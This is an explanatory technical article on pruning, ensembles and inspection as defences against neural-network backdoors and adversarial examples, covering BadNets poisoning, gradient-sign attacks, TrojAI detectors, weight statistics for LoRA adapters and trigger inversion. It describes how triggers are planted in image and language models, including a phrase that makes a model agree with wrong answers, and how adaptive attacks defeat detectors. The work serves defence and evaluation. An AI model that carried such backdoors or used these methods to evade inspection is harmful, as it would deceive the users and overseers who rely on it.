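# Pruning, ensembles and model inspection as security mitigations for neural networks

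## Backdoors, adversarial examples and how defences are measured

Defenders use pruning, ensembles and model inspection to protect neural networks against two kinds of attack, backdoors and adversarial examples. Pruning removes parts of a network, an ensemble combines the answers of several networks, and inspection examines a network before anyone relies on it. Sanitisation, which alters a network to remove something harmful, often accompanies inspection. A backdoor (or trojan) is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, and it appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at the time of use, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. A defence that works against one attack may do nothing against the other.

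### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values in it. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class it knows, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. In between, the computation passes through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds a constant (the bias) and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function φ. For a whole layer *i* this gives

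$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_i$ holds the layer's outputs, or activations. Networks for images usually contain convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, a filter, passes over the picture and responds to one kind of local pattern, such as an edge.

During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers on labelled examples with the correct labels, computes an error score (the loss) and adjusts the weights step by step to lower it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. Developers can't simply read a network's behaviour off millions of weights, so they judge a finished network mainly by its accuracy on examples kept out of training, a test that attackers design backdoors to pass.

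### Backdoors: the BadNets experiments

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a standard network for recognising handwritten digits without changing its design. They used data poisoning, which means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. They copied a random share of the training images, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label of their choice and trained the network on the originals and copies together. They ran the single-pixel attack 90 times, once for every pairing of a true digit with a false one. Error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the images with the pixel. The attack still worked when poisoned copies made up only 10% of the training set.

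The researchers next attacked a detector that sorts US road signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They poisoned three networks, using a yellow square as the trigger in the first, a picture of a bomb in the second and a picture of a flower in the third, each about the size of a Post-it note. The networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unmarked signs their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned network. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The averages hide a drop in the bomb-trigger network's accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer might have noticed by checking each class separately.

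The backdoor also survived retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a poisoned network on clean Swedish road signs, as a customer adapting a downloaded model would. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs marked with the trigger. In the original network, they had found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on ordinary ones. If a backdoor uses neurons of its own, a defender might be able to remove it by pruning them.

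### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example needs no accomplice during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a photograph by an amount too small to see, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave it a different label. The photograph shows a panda, and the network's new answer was "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes in reproducing it. The change added to the picture was

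$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here *J* is the loss, θ the network's weights, *x* the picture and *y* its correct label. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss, and the attacker moves every value by the same step ε in that direction. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record.

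Such a small step is enough because the effects add up across inputs. If a neuron has *n* inputs and its weights have an average size *m*, the attack shifts the neuron's weighted sum by ε*mn*. With 100,000 inputs and ε at 0.007, the shift is 700 times the size of a typical weight, although no single input has changed visibly. On handwritten digits, with a larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Inputs that fool one network also often fool another with a different design or different training data, which matters for ensembles.

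A backdoor and an adversarial weakness can look the same from outside, since adding a patch to the input can change the model's answer in either case. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes this resemblance as a persistent source of false alarms in backdoor detection. The programme's testers had to make their trial models reasonably robust to adversarial examples so that a planted backdoor would stand out from an accidental flaw. Removing a backdoor therefore leaves a model's accidental flaws in place.

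### Whom the defender has to trust

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For backdoors and adversarial examples, the attacker is usually someone who supplies the training data, supplies the model, or sends inputs to the model once it is running.

In the outsourcing scenario of *BadNets*, the customer provides the network's design and the training data, and a contractor returns the trained weights. The customer accepts them if accuracy on a private test set reaches a target. The threat is the contractor, who can alter the training procedure or set weights by hand. Checking the data would not help, because the customer supplied them. A company that trains its own model on text or images from the web has no contractor to worry about. Its risk lies in the data, and Reese and colleagues point out that nobody can validate every sample at this scale. With adversarial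 examples, the attacker is a user, and both the training data and the supplier may be trustworthy.

A backdoor attacker needs access twice, first to plant the behaviour and later to present the trigger to the working model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. They also classify attackers by how much they know about the model. White-box access means access to the model's weights, and black-box access means access to its outputs only. Black-box attackers are weaker but can still find adversarial examples, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do so.

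### The measures and the attacks they address

Pruning removes chosen weights, neurons or filters from a network or sets them to zero. Engineers use it mostly to make networks smaller and faster. As a defence against backdoors, it depends on choosing parts that the backdoor relies on but that contribute little to the network's performance on normal inputs.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one decision, by averaging or by vote. It protects only to the extent that an attack that works on one model fails on the others. The models may differ in design, or each may be trained on a different part of the training data, and these arrangements serve different purposes.

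Model inspection means examining a trained model, without changing it, to judge whether it contains a backdoor. One approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical signs of tampering in the weights. Another, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that would act as a trigger.

Sanitisation changes a model's weights to remove a backdoor, whether or not anyone has found one. Two methods are pruning and fine-tuning on clean data, which defenders often combine.

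| Measure | Attack | Point of access |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Mainly backdoors | Weights of a finished model, whether the data source or the supplier was at fault |
| Ensemble with members trained on separate parts of the data | Data poisoning, including backdoors | Training data |
| Ensemble with members that differ in design or training | Adversarial examples | Inputs at the time of use |
| Inspection | Backdoors | A finished model, before use |
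| Sanitisation | Backdoors | A finished model, before use |

### Where NIST places them

The taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2e2025, is a voluntary reference that surveys published research. Vassilev and colleagues divide backdoor mitigations into four classes. Training data sanitisation removes suspicious samples before training. Trigger reconstruction is their term for trigger inversion. Model inspection and sanitisation involves examining a finished model and, if a backdoor is found, repairing it by pruning, retraining or fine-tuning. Certified defences come with a proof. They include ensembles such as Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so that a poisoned sample can affect only one model.

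"Sanitisation" may refer to a dataset or a model, so recording only that a developer "applied sanitisation" leaves it unclear which was meant. NIST describes pruning as a step that follows detection, but a defender can also prune on suspicion alone. Vassilev and colleagues warn that researchers designed most of these mitigations for convolutional image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns, and that triggers that vary with the input or consist of a natural feature make both trigger reconstruction and inspection harder.

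Attacks with adversarial examples appear in the taxonomy under the name of evasion, with a different list. Many proposed defences failed once stronger attacks arrived, and Vassilev and colleagues name three classes that have proved resilient:

- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues it cut the error on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%.
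- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times over and returns the most frequent answer, which permits a proof that small changes cannot alter it.
- Formal verification uses mathematical tools to check a network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs, so far at a cost that keeps it from large models.

All three reduce accuracy or require more computation. Pruning, inspection and ordinary ensembles are not on this list. NIST's passage on pruning is about backdoors, so it does not support a supplier's claim that pruning protects against adversarial examples.

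### Attack success rate, clean accuracy and Fidelity

For a backdoored model, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs it gets right. A good repair lowers the ASR and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

Even the ASR should be compared with a baseline, the error rate of a network without the backdoor on the same marked inputs. In one of the road-sign experiments, the attacker wanted any wrong answer, and the poisoned network classified only 1.3% of the marked signs correctly. But accuracy also fell in the network without the backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%, because a yellow square covered part of each sign. Some of the errors counted as attack successes would therefore occur without a backdoor, and no repair can be expected to remove them.

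The TrojAI programme combined the two figures in a score named Fidelity. Reese and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

The left-hand factor is the relative fall in attack success, and the right-hand factor is the share of accuracy the model keeps. Large language models have no single accuracy figure, so the programme used their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

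Suppose that a repair lowers the ASR from 0.98 to 0.10 and clean accuracy from 0.92 to 0.90. The relative fall is 0.88 / 0.98 = 0.898, the share of accuracy kept is 0.90 / 0.92 = 0.978, and Fidelity is 0.898 × 0.978, or about 0.88. Quite different repairs earn the same score:

| Repair | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
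| B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.825 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

After repair A, the trigger still works 10% of the time. This offers little protection for a door lock or a malware filter, because the attacker can try again with another input. Repair B lowers the trigger's success rate to 2% but raises the error rate on ordinary inputs from 8% to 17.5%. Repair C was applied to a backdoor that was already unreliable.

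Fidelity also does not measure what the model outputs for a triggered input after the defence. If a marked stop sign was classified as a speed limit sign and is now classified as a warning sign, the ASR has fallen but the car still does not stop. The score is not meaningful for a model that never had a backdoor, because the ASR beforehand is at or near zero, yet sanitising such a model can considerably reduce its accuracy. The TrojAI leaderboard therefore kept separate averages for accuracy on triggered inputs, clean accuracy in poisoned models and clean accuracy in clean models. Anyone who reports a Fidelity score should include the four numbers used to calculate it.

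### Four kinds of claim

In most published results, researchers chose particular triggers, poisoning methods and models, and found that the defence worked against those attacks. Such a result is evidence about those attacks and others much like them. The attacker in the experiment usually did not know about the defence, but a real attacker may know about it from the published paper.

A stronger claim is that a defence survived an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. This counts for more because such attacks have defeated many published defences. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that circumvented 13 published defences against adversarial examples with attacks tailored to each, and an earlier study that bypassed ten methods for detecting such inputs. A defence's survival still depends on how hard and how skilfully the attackers tried.

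Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated limit, such as a maximum total change to an image or a maximum number of poisoned training samples. The proof does not cover attacks that exceed the limit. Each certificate applies to one prediction, and randomised smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs. A claim of "certified robustness" is therefore incomplete without the limit and the share of test inputs certified at that limit.

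Proofs can also show the limits of a defence. Vassilev and colleagues report a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless one assumes something about the attack. The paper with this result offers a working detection method, which assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Vassilev and colleagues also report a way to plant trojans that nobody can detect, though whether it is practical is still an open question. Reese and colleagues see the work on undetectable trojans as a reason to put more effort into mitigation, which can weaken a backdoor without finding it.

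## Inspecting a model's weights without running it

Suppose a company downloads a model that someone else trained. It has the weights, and perhaps also the base model the supplier started from, but it does not know of any trigger and has no particular reason to suspect one. In weight analysis, an inspector looks for evidence of a backdoor in the weights themselves. The inspector does not have to guess a trigger or run a model that may misbehave, and a check can take less than a second. But no weight is suspicious in itself, so the inspector can identify unusual weights only by comparing them with those of other models.

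### From reference models to a threshold

The inspector first collects reference models. The most useful are the base model and several clean fine-tunes of it, which show how much ordinary training changes the weights. Some methods also need models with known backdoors.

If the supplier fine-tuned a known base model, the inspector subtracts the base weights from the suspect model's weights and studies the difference, ΔW. If the supplier trained the model from scratch, the inspector has no base weights to subtract. Comparing weights by position doesn't work either, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Weights at the same position in two networks therefore don't correspond, and the inspector needs statistics that do not depend on neuron order.

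Simple weight statistics include the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer and the spread of the weights. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures a layer's overall size. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. The inspector computes these statistics for the suspect model and the reference models, and sets a threshold beyond which a model counts as suspicious.

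Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, inspected the weights of LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that users download and add to a large language model. Each adapter changed 196 matrices. Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of each change, adjusted it for the size of the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. The standard deviation ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) for four clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for 30 poisoned ones. Flagging every adapter above 1.052 therefore caught all the poisoned adapters and none of the clean ones.

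That separation is less reliable than it looks. The gap between the two groups, 0.010, is about a third of the width of the clean range, and that range comes from only four adapters, so another clean adapter could easily cross the threshold. Lelle also compared 19 statistics on these adapters, and this was the best of them. The threshold did not work for adapters of a different rank, a setting that limits how complex the weight change can be. The rank 16 threshold missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and choose matching references, but may not know other training settings, such as the learning rate.

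### The TrojAI programme

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways to detect backdoors in finished models. In 2022 it extended the programme to cover more types of model and ways to remove backdoors, and it published the final report in January 2026.

Research teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, and NIST ran them on hidden models using machines cut off from the network. This kept the teams from studying the test models by hand. According to Reese and colleagues, the testers built 19,264 models during the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters (adjustable values).

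The programme ran in rounds, each on one kind of task. In a typical round, the testers released a set of labelled training models, used a test set for the public leaderboard and held back a third set. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, which let them improve their test scores by trial and error. The testers therefore used the held-back models to check whether detectors had been tuned too closely to the test set (overfitting). Later rounds had fewer training models, in some cases just one clean and one poisoned.

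A detector had to return a probability *p* that a model contained a backdoor. At first the main score was cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* for a poisoned model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one, averaged over all models. Lower is better, and a detector that always returns 0.5 scores 0.69. A detector that returns 0.999 for a clean model scores 6.9 on that model, so teams learned to avoid extreme values and spent much of their time adjusting probabilities.

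The programme later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUC is a fairer way to rank detectors, but it does not depend on a threshold, and an inspector judging a single model needs one. The inspector cannot work out from a high AUC alone how many clean models a given threshold would flag.

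### Weight statistics and linear classifiers

One TrojAI team computed weight statistics for each layer, or for separate channels within a layer, and trained standard classifiers on them, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Another team, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), tested whether a much simpler classifier would work if given the weights themselves, in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. In one set of image classifiers, they found that the average Frobenius norm separated clean from poisoned models no better than chance, contrary to their initial idea that a poisoned model should have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the norm of every block of weights was right 64% of the time, which suggested that the norms did contain information about poisoning, spread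 over many small differences.

Their method treats each weight as a possible clue:

1. Subtract the reference model and divide each block of weights by its standard deviation, so that blocks on different scales become comparable.
2. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from poisoned training models on their own.
3. Within those blocks, keep the 1,000 single weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.
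4. Train a logistic regression on them, which gives each selected weight a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum to a probability.

The table gives the AUC of both approaches on hidden test models. A dash means that the team reported no result for that round.

| Round | Task of the inspected models | Weight statistics | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 |
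| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – |

Both approaches worked well in most rounds and required little computation. The weight-statistics team usually processed all the models in a round in less than an hour, although round 13 took about 34 hours because there were so many features. The cross-entropy scores were weaker. In round 18, weight statistics scored 0.97, worse than the 0.69 of a detector that always outputs a probability of 0.5, because it assigned very high probabilities to some wrong answers.

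The linear classifier's most informative failure was in round 13, where the test models differed from the training models and contained different triggers. It did little better than guessing. Only one team got an AUC above 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion, which requires running the model. The linear method can still work on an unfamiliar trigger. In a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained it on models with one trigger and tested it on models with another, and AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00.

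They had trained those models from scratch, so the order of the neurons carried no information. To get those results, they sorted the weights in each block by size, which discards the positions but keeps all the values. Sorting raised AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on another set of models trained from scratch, which classified road signs. On fine-tuned models, where positions do carry information, sorting could lower AUC, which fell from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design in round 11.

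### Features that ignore the order of neurons

A team from the research institute SRI International tried to learn order-independent features instead of choosing them by hand. Take a function of three weights with constant, linear and quadratic terms. In general it has 13 coefficients. If its value must stay the same however the weights are rearranged, many of the coefficients have to be equal, and only four free ones remain:

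$$f = a + bS + cS^2 + dQ$$

Here *S* is the sum of the three weights and *Q* the sum of their squares, and neither depends on the order of the weights. The team built networks from operations with this property. On small models that detect malicious PDF files, a network given the raw weights reached an AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for one given histograms of the weights and related values. But raw weights take up too much memory in larger models. Ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. With histograms, AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 over five rounds, and the method was rarely among the leaders.

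A team at the University of California, San Diego, found a sign of a backdoor that can be checked without a reference model. If a trigger sends every kind of input to one class, the last layer must treat a wide range of features as evidence for that class, so the weights leading to that class often have an unusually large sum. The team compared the sums for all classes using Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. The method assumes that the features entering the last layer are never negative, as in many common designs. Normal variation between classes depends on the network's design, so clean and poisoned examples still help set the threshold.

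### Meta-classifiers and their example models

The linear method is a meta-classifier, meaning a classifier whose inputs are whole models. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known earlier example, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection). It was designed for inspectors with black-box access, so it uses a model's outputs and does not need its weights.

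The inspector trains many small "shadow" models for the same task as the suspect, half of them clean and half with backdoors. For the poisoned half, a program draws triggers at random. It picks a region *m* of the input, a pattern *t*, a transparency α and a target label, and changes each selected training input *x* to

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big)$$

The pattern covers or blends with the original input inside the region and leaves the rest unchanged. Once the shadow models are ready, the inspector sends ten queries to each and joins the answers into one list of numbers, which has 100 entries for a task with ten classes. A small neural network learns to tell the lists of clean models from those of poisoned ones. The queries start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the network to make the answers as informative as possible. The inspector then sends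 the same ten queries to the suspect model.

Xu and colleagues used 2,048 clean and 2,048 poisoned shadow models for each task, and another 512 to check the result. Average AUC exceeded 97% across images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, with a low of 89% on the reviews. The shadow models didn't need to be as accurate as the models under inspection. On one image task, their accuracy was 39%, against 61% for the inspected models. A version that the researchers hardened against attackers who know the whole system still reached an AUC of about 90%.

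The meta-classifier needs thousands of models because each one is only a single training example. The models must also cover many trigger shapes, positions and target labels, or the classifier will learn to recognise only a few particular attacks. A version that Xu and colleagues trained only on clean models scored 99.98% on one of the electricity tests but no better than chance on one of the handwritten-digit tests. However, results were already good with 128 models of each kind, and the linear method generally needs about 50 in total.

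Even 50 models is a lot when each is a language model with billions of parameters. In TrojAI's two detection rounds for large language models, the testers released 11 and 12 training models.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

The methods described so far return a score for the whole model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) showed that the weight changes in a fine-tuned language model can also reveal part of the trigger. The method needs the suspect model, its base model and about five clean fine-tunes of that base, but no poisoned examples. It runs only the base model, which the inspector already trusts.

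A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token inside the network as a list of numbers. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a certain token, the matrices that read this token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it strongly. For each token *k* and layer *l*, Khilar multiplied the weight change by the token's representation *x* at that layer and measured the size of the result:

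$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \lVert \Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k] \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of matrices that read the token at layer *l*, and the formula takes the average over the group. A ranking by this raw score is nearly useless, because any fine-tune of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens strongly. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converted each score into a standard score:

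$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and standard deviation of that token's score in comparisons between clean fine-tunes. Suppose one token scores 5.0 in the suspect, with a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standard score is 0.5. Another token scores only 2.0, but its clean average is 1.0 and its standard deviation 0.1, so its standard score is 10, and it is the one to look at. On three backdoors where Khilar compared the two rankings, the standard score found a trigger token every time and the raw score never did.

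In one test, a model answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. The training data also contained harmless phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", followed by correct answers, so that a method could not succeed just by detecting an unusual opening. The method ranked "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

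Khilar wrote down the procedure before running the main tests and counted a success only if the top candidate exactly matched a token in the trigger. The procedure succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, two small language models of different design. The 14 models shared six trigger phrases, so they are not unrelated cases. All had learned the same artificial task.

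When Khilar used the scores only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, two clean models crossed the threshold because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms. Adaptive attacks were a more serious problem. Khilar built attacks using knowledge of the method, and these reduced recovery to none of 16 models in one experiment and none of two in another while keeping the backdoor's attack success rate at 1.00.

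Khilar also tested whether the scanned weights made the backdoor work. Restoring them all to their base-model values left the attack success rate at 0.97. In another model, the method still returned the trigger even though the backdoor had stopped working. The sign is therefore a by-product of the training that planted the backdoor, and it does not show a defender which weights to remove.

This fits the explanation in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of a similar score. Such a score picks out whatever the model learned to read during fine-tuning, including the ordinary words of the training prompts as well as the trigger. An inspector who obtains a candidate word must still run the suspect model, preferably in isolation, to check whether the word changes its behaviour.

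The same caution applies to reports that look for a backdoor's effect instead of its trigger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes giving a language model a one-page summary of a weight change to review. The summary can't show the trigger. Clean fine-tuning also changes the last layer, so a large score there is not enough to identify a backdoor.

### Why large models are harder

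On question answering, Huster and colleagues found that the linear method worked better on the simpler models Electra and DistilBERT than on RoBERTa. Their explanation is that a backdoor has to change some weights noticeably in a network that needs nearly all its capacity for its task, while a network with spare capacity can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes, each within the normal range. Reese and colleagues report the same trend for weight statistics when the dataset and trigger stay fixed. They add that larger models also produce more features, so a classifier needs more example models to learn which features matter.

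Lelle found that the spread of the norms separated clean from poisoned adapters with an AUC of 1.000 on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 2.5. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUC fell to 0.65, and no related statistic exceeded 0.70. An adapter's random starting values affected the spread more than the poisoning did.

The comparison has weaknesses. It includes only four clean adapters at the larger size, and some of the 19 poisoned ones had backdoors that barely worked. The three adapters with the fewest poisoned examples had an average ASR of 6%, so there may have been little to detect. But poisoning was also easier at the larger size. With 15 poisoned training examples, the average ASR was 96% in the larger model and 31% in the smaller one.

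Factors other than size also affect the results. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the same statistic scored just 0.56, while the average of the norms separated all six adapters perfectly. Measures of how concentrated a change is in a few directions were nearly useless on Lelle's first set of adapters, yet *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect results with statistics of this general kind on unseen adapters from three model families. An inspector can't assume that a statistic that works on one base model will work on another, and needs adapters for the new model that are already known to be clean or backdoored to test it.

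The evidence for the largest models is thin. Khilar tested the standard score only on models with up to 0.5 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th.

### What a clean result means

Suppose an inspector compares a suspect model with 20 clean fine-tunes of the same base model and finds nothing unusual. The inspector also planted 20 backdoors in copies of that base model, and the same check at the same threshold found 18 of them. The inspector can then say that the suspect does not stand out from those clean models on a test that finds most backdoors of the kinds planted. Without the planted backdoors, the result would mean much less, because a test that never detects anything would also find nothing in the suspect.

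Neither version justifies saying that the model has no backdoor. Reese and colleagues write that detection can always produce false negatives. The attacker may have used a different kind of trigger or known about the test, and there are proofs that some backdoors can escape any efficient inspection. If the references come from another base model or a very different training procedure, the inspector can't say much even about ordinary backdoors.

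The result also applies only to the file the inspector examined. Pruning and quantisation (storing weights with less precision) can change the distribution of weights in ways that imitate or hide the signs of a backdoor, so inspection should come before compression where possible. If a supplier has merged an adapter into a base model that the inspector does not have, the inspector cannot recover the weight change or use methods that depend on it.

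A positive result is a reason to withhold the model and investigate further, but it does not prove that the supplier tampered with it. Most of these methods give only a probability, with no trigger to test, and an unusual training procedure can push a clean model over the threshold.

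## Inspecting a model by searching for its trigger

Trigger inversion produces a candidate trigger, which the inspector can add to ordinary inputs to see whether the model's answers change. Most versions don't need a collection of reference models, but they have to run the suspect model many times, and each finds only the kind of trigger it searches for.

### Neural Cleanse

A trigger for an image classifier usually has to make the model assign any picture to the attacker's chosen class, and it has to be small enough to escape notice. In a backdoored model, a very small change is therefore enough to move any picture into that class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest change that does this for each class, then looks for a class that needs a much smaller change than the others.

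A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ contains colours, and the mask *m* contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, which sets how far the pattern replaces the picture there:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For a possible target class $y_t$, the method solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

Here *f* is the model, *X* a set of clean pictures, ℓ the loss and |*m*| the sum of the mask's values. The left-hand term is low when the model assigns the marked pictures to $y_t$, and the right-hand term penalises large masks. The search adjusts *m* and Δ step by step, the way training adjusts weights, but leaves the model unchanged. It also varies λ so that the model keeps assigning more than 99% of the marked pictures to $y_t$.

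The result is one mask size per class. To decide whether the smallest is abnormal, the method uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD. The constant makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

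The following figures are invented, as an illustration for a classifier of handwritten digits:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 58 | 71 | 66 | 12 | 75 | 69 | 54 | 80 | 64 |
| Distance from median | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 53 | 10 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 1 |
| Anomaly index | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

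The median size is 65 and the median distance is 6.5, so the divisor is 1.4826 × 6.5 = 9.64. Class 4 has an index of 53 / 9.64 = 5.5, and the method flags it. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, class 4 would score only about 2.7, because its own small mask increases the measured spread.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They poisoned four themselves, with a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger, and got two face-recognition models from the team behind another attack. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean counterpart. In four of the six, the method flagged only the attacker's class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 unattacked classes. The researchers consider these flags useful warnings because those classes are easier to reach than the rest.

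The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images but differed from the attacker's. On handwritten digits, the original trigger's size was 16 and the recovered one's was 12. In one of the borrowed face-recognition models, the recovered trigger was less than a tenth of the original size and was in a different place. An inspector who finds a pattern therefore knows that the model has a shortcut to a class, but may not know what the attacker's trigger looks like.

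The search took 14.6 seconds per class on the 1,283-class model, or 5.2 hours in all, and could take up to 17 days on larger models. Stopping the search early, then completing it only for the most promising classes and a random sample for comparison, cut the total to 1.3 hours.

### Starting from neurons or from words

Neural Cleanse searches the pixels for a trigger without using information about where in the network a backdoor might be. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), which Liu and colleagues published in the same year, examines the neurons first. It runs the model on clean images, sets one neuron at a time to a range of values and records how the class scores change. If a neuron pushes every image towards the same class, ABS searches for a small input pattern that activates it and checks whether the pattern changes the model's answers. This narrows the search when a few neurons carry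 the backdoor, as in the road-sign network of Gu and colleagues. A backdoor that depends on many neurons is harder to find this way.

Text poses a different problem, because the search moves in small steps and words have no small steps between them. PICCOLO, a method for text classifiers that Liu, Shen and colleagues published in 2022, replaces each unknown trigger word with a set of weights over the whole vocabulary. The model receives the weighted average of the words' numerical representations, so the search can shift weight gradually from one word to another. The method then has to convert the result back into real words and test those, because a blend of several words may change the model's answer when none of the words does so alone.

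### The verdict of the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially in the later phases, when the models were larger. A larger network hides the statistical traces used in weight analysis, but a working trigger still has to change the network's output. Trigger inversion was also the only approach that did well in the object-detection round with unfamiliar triggers.

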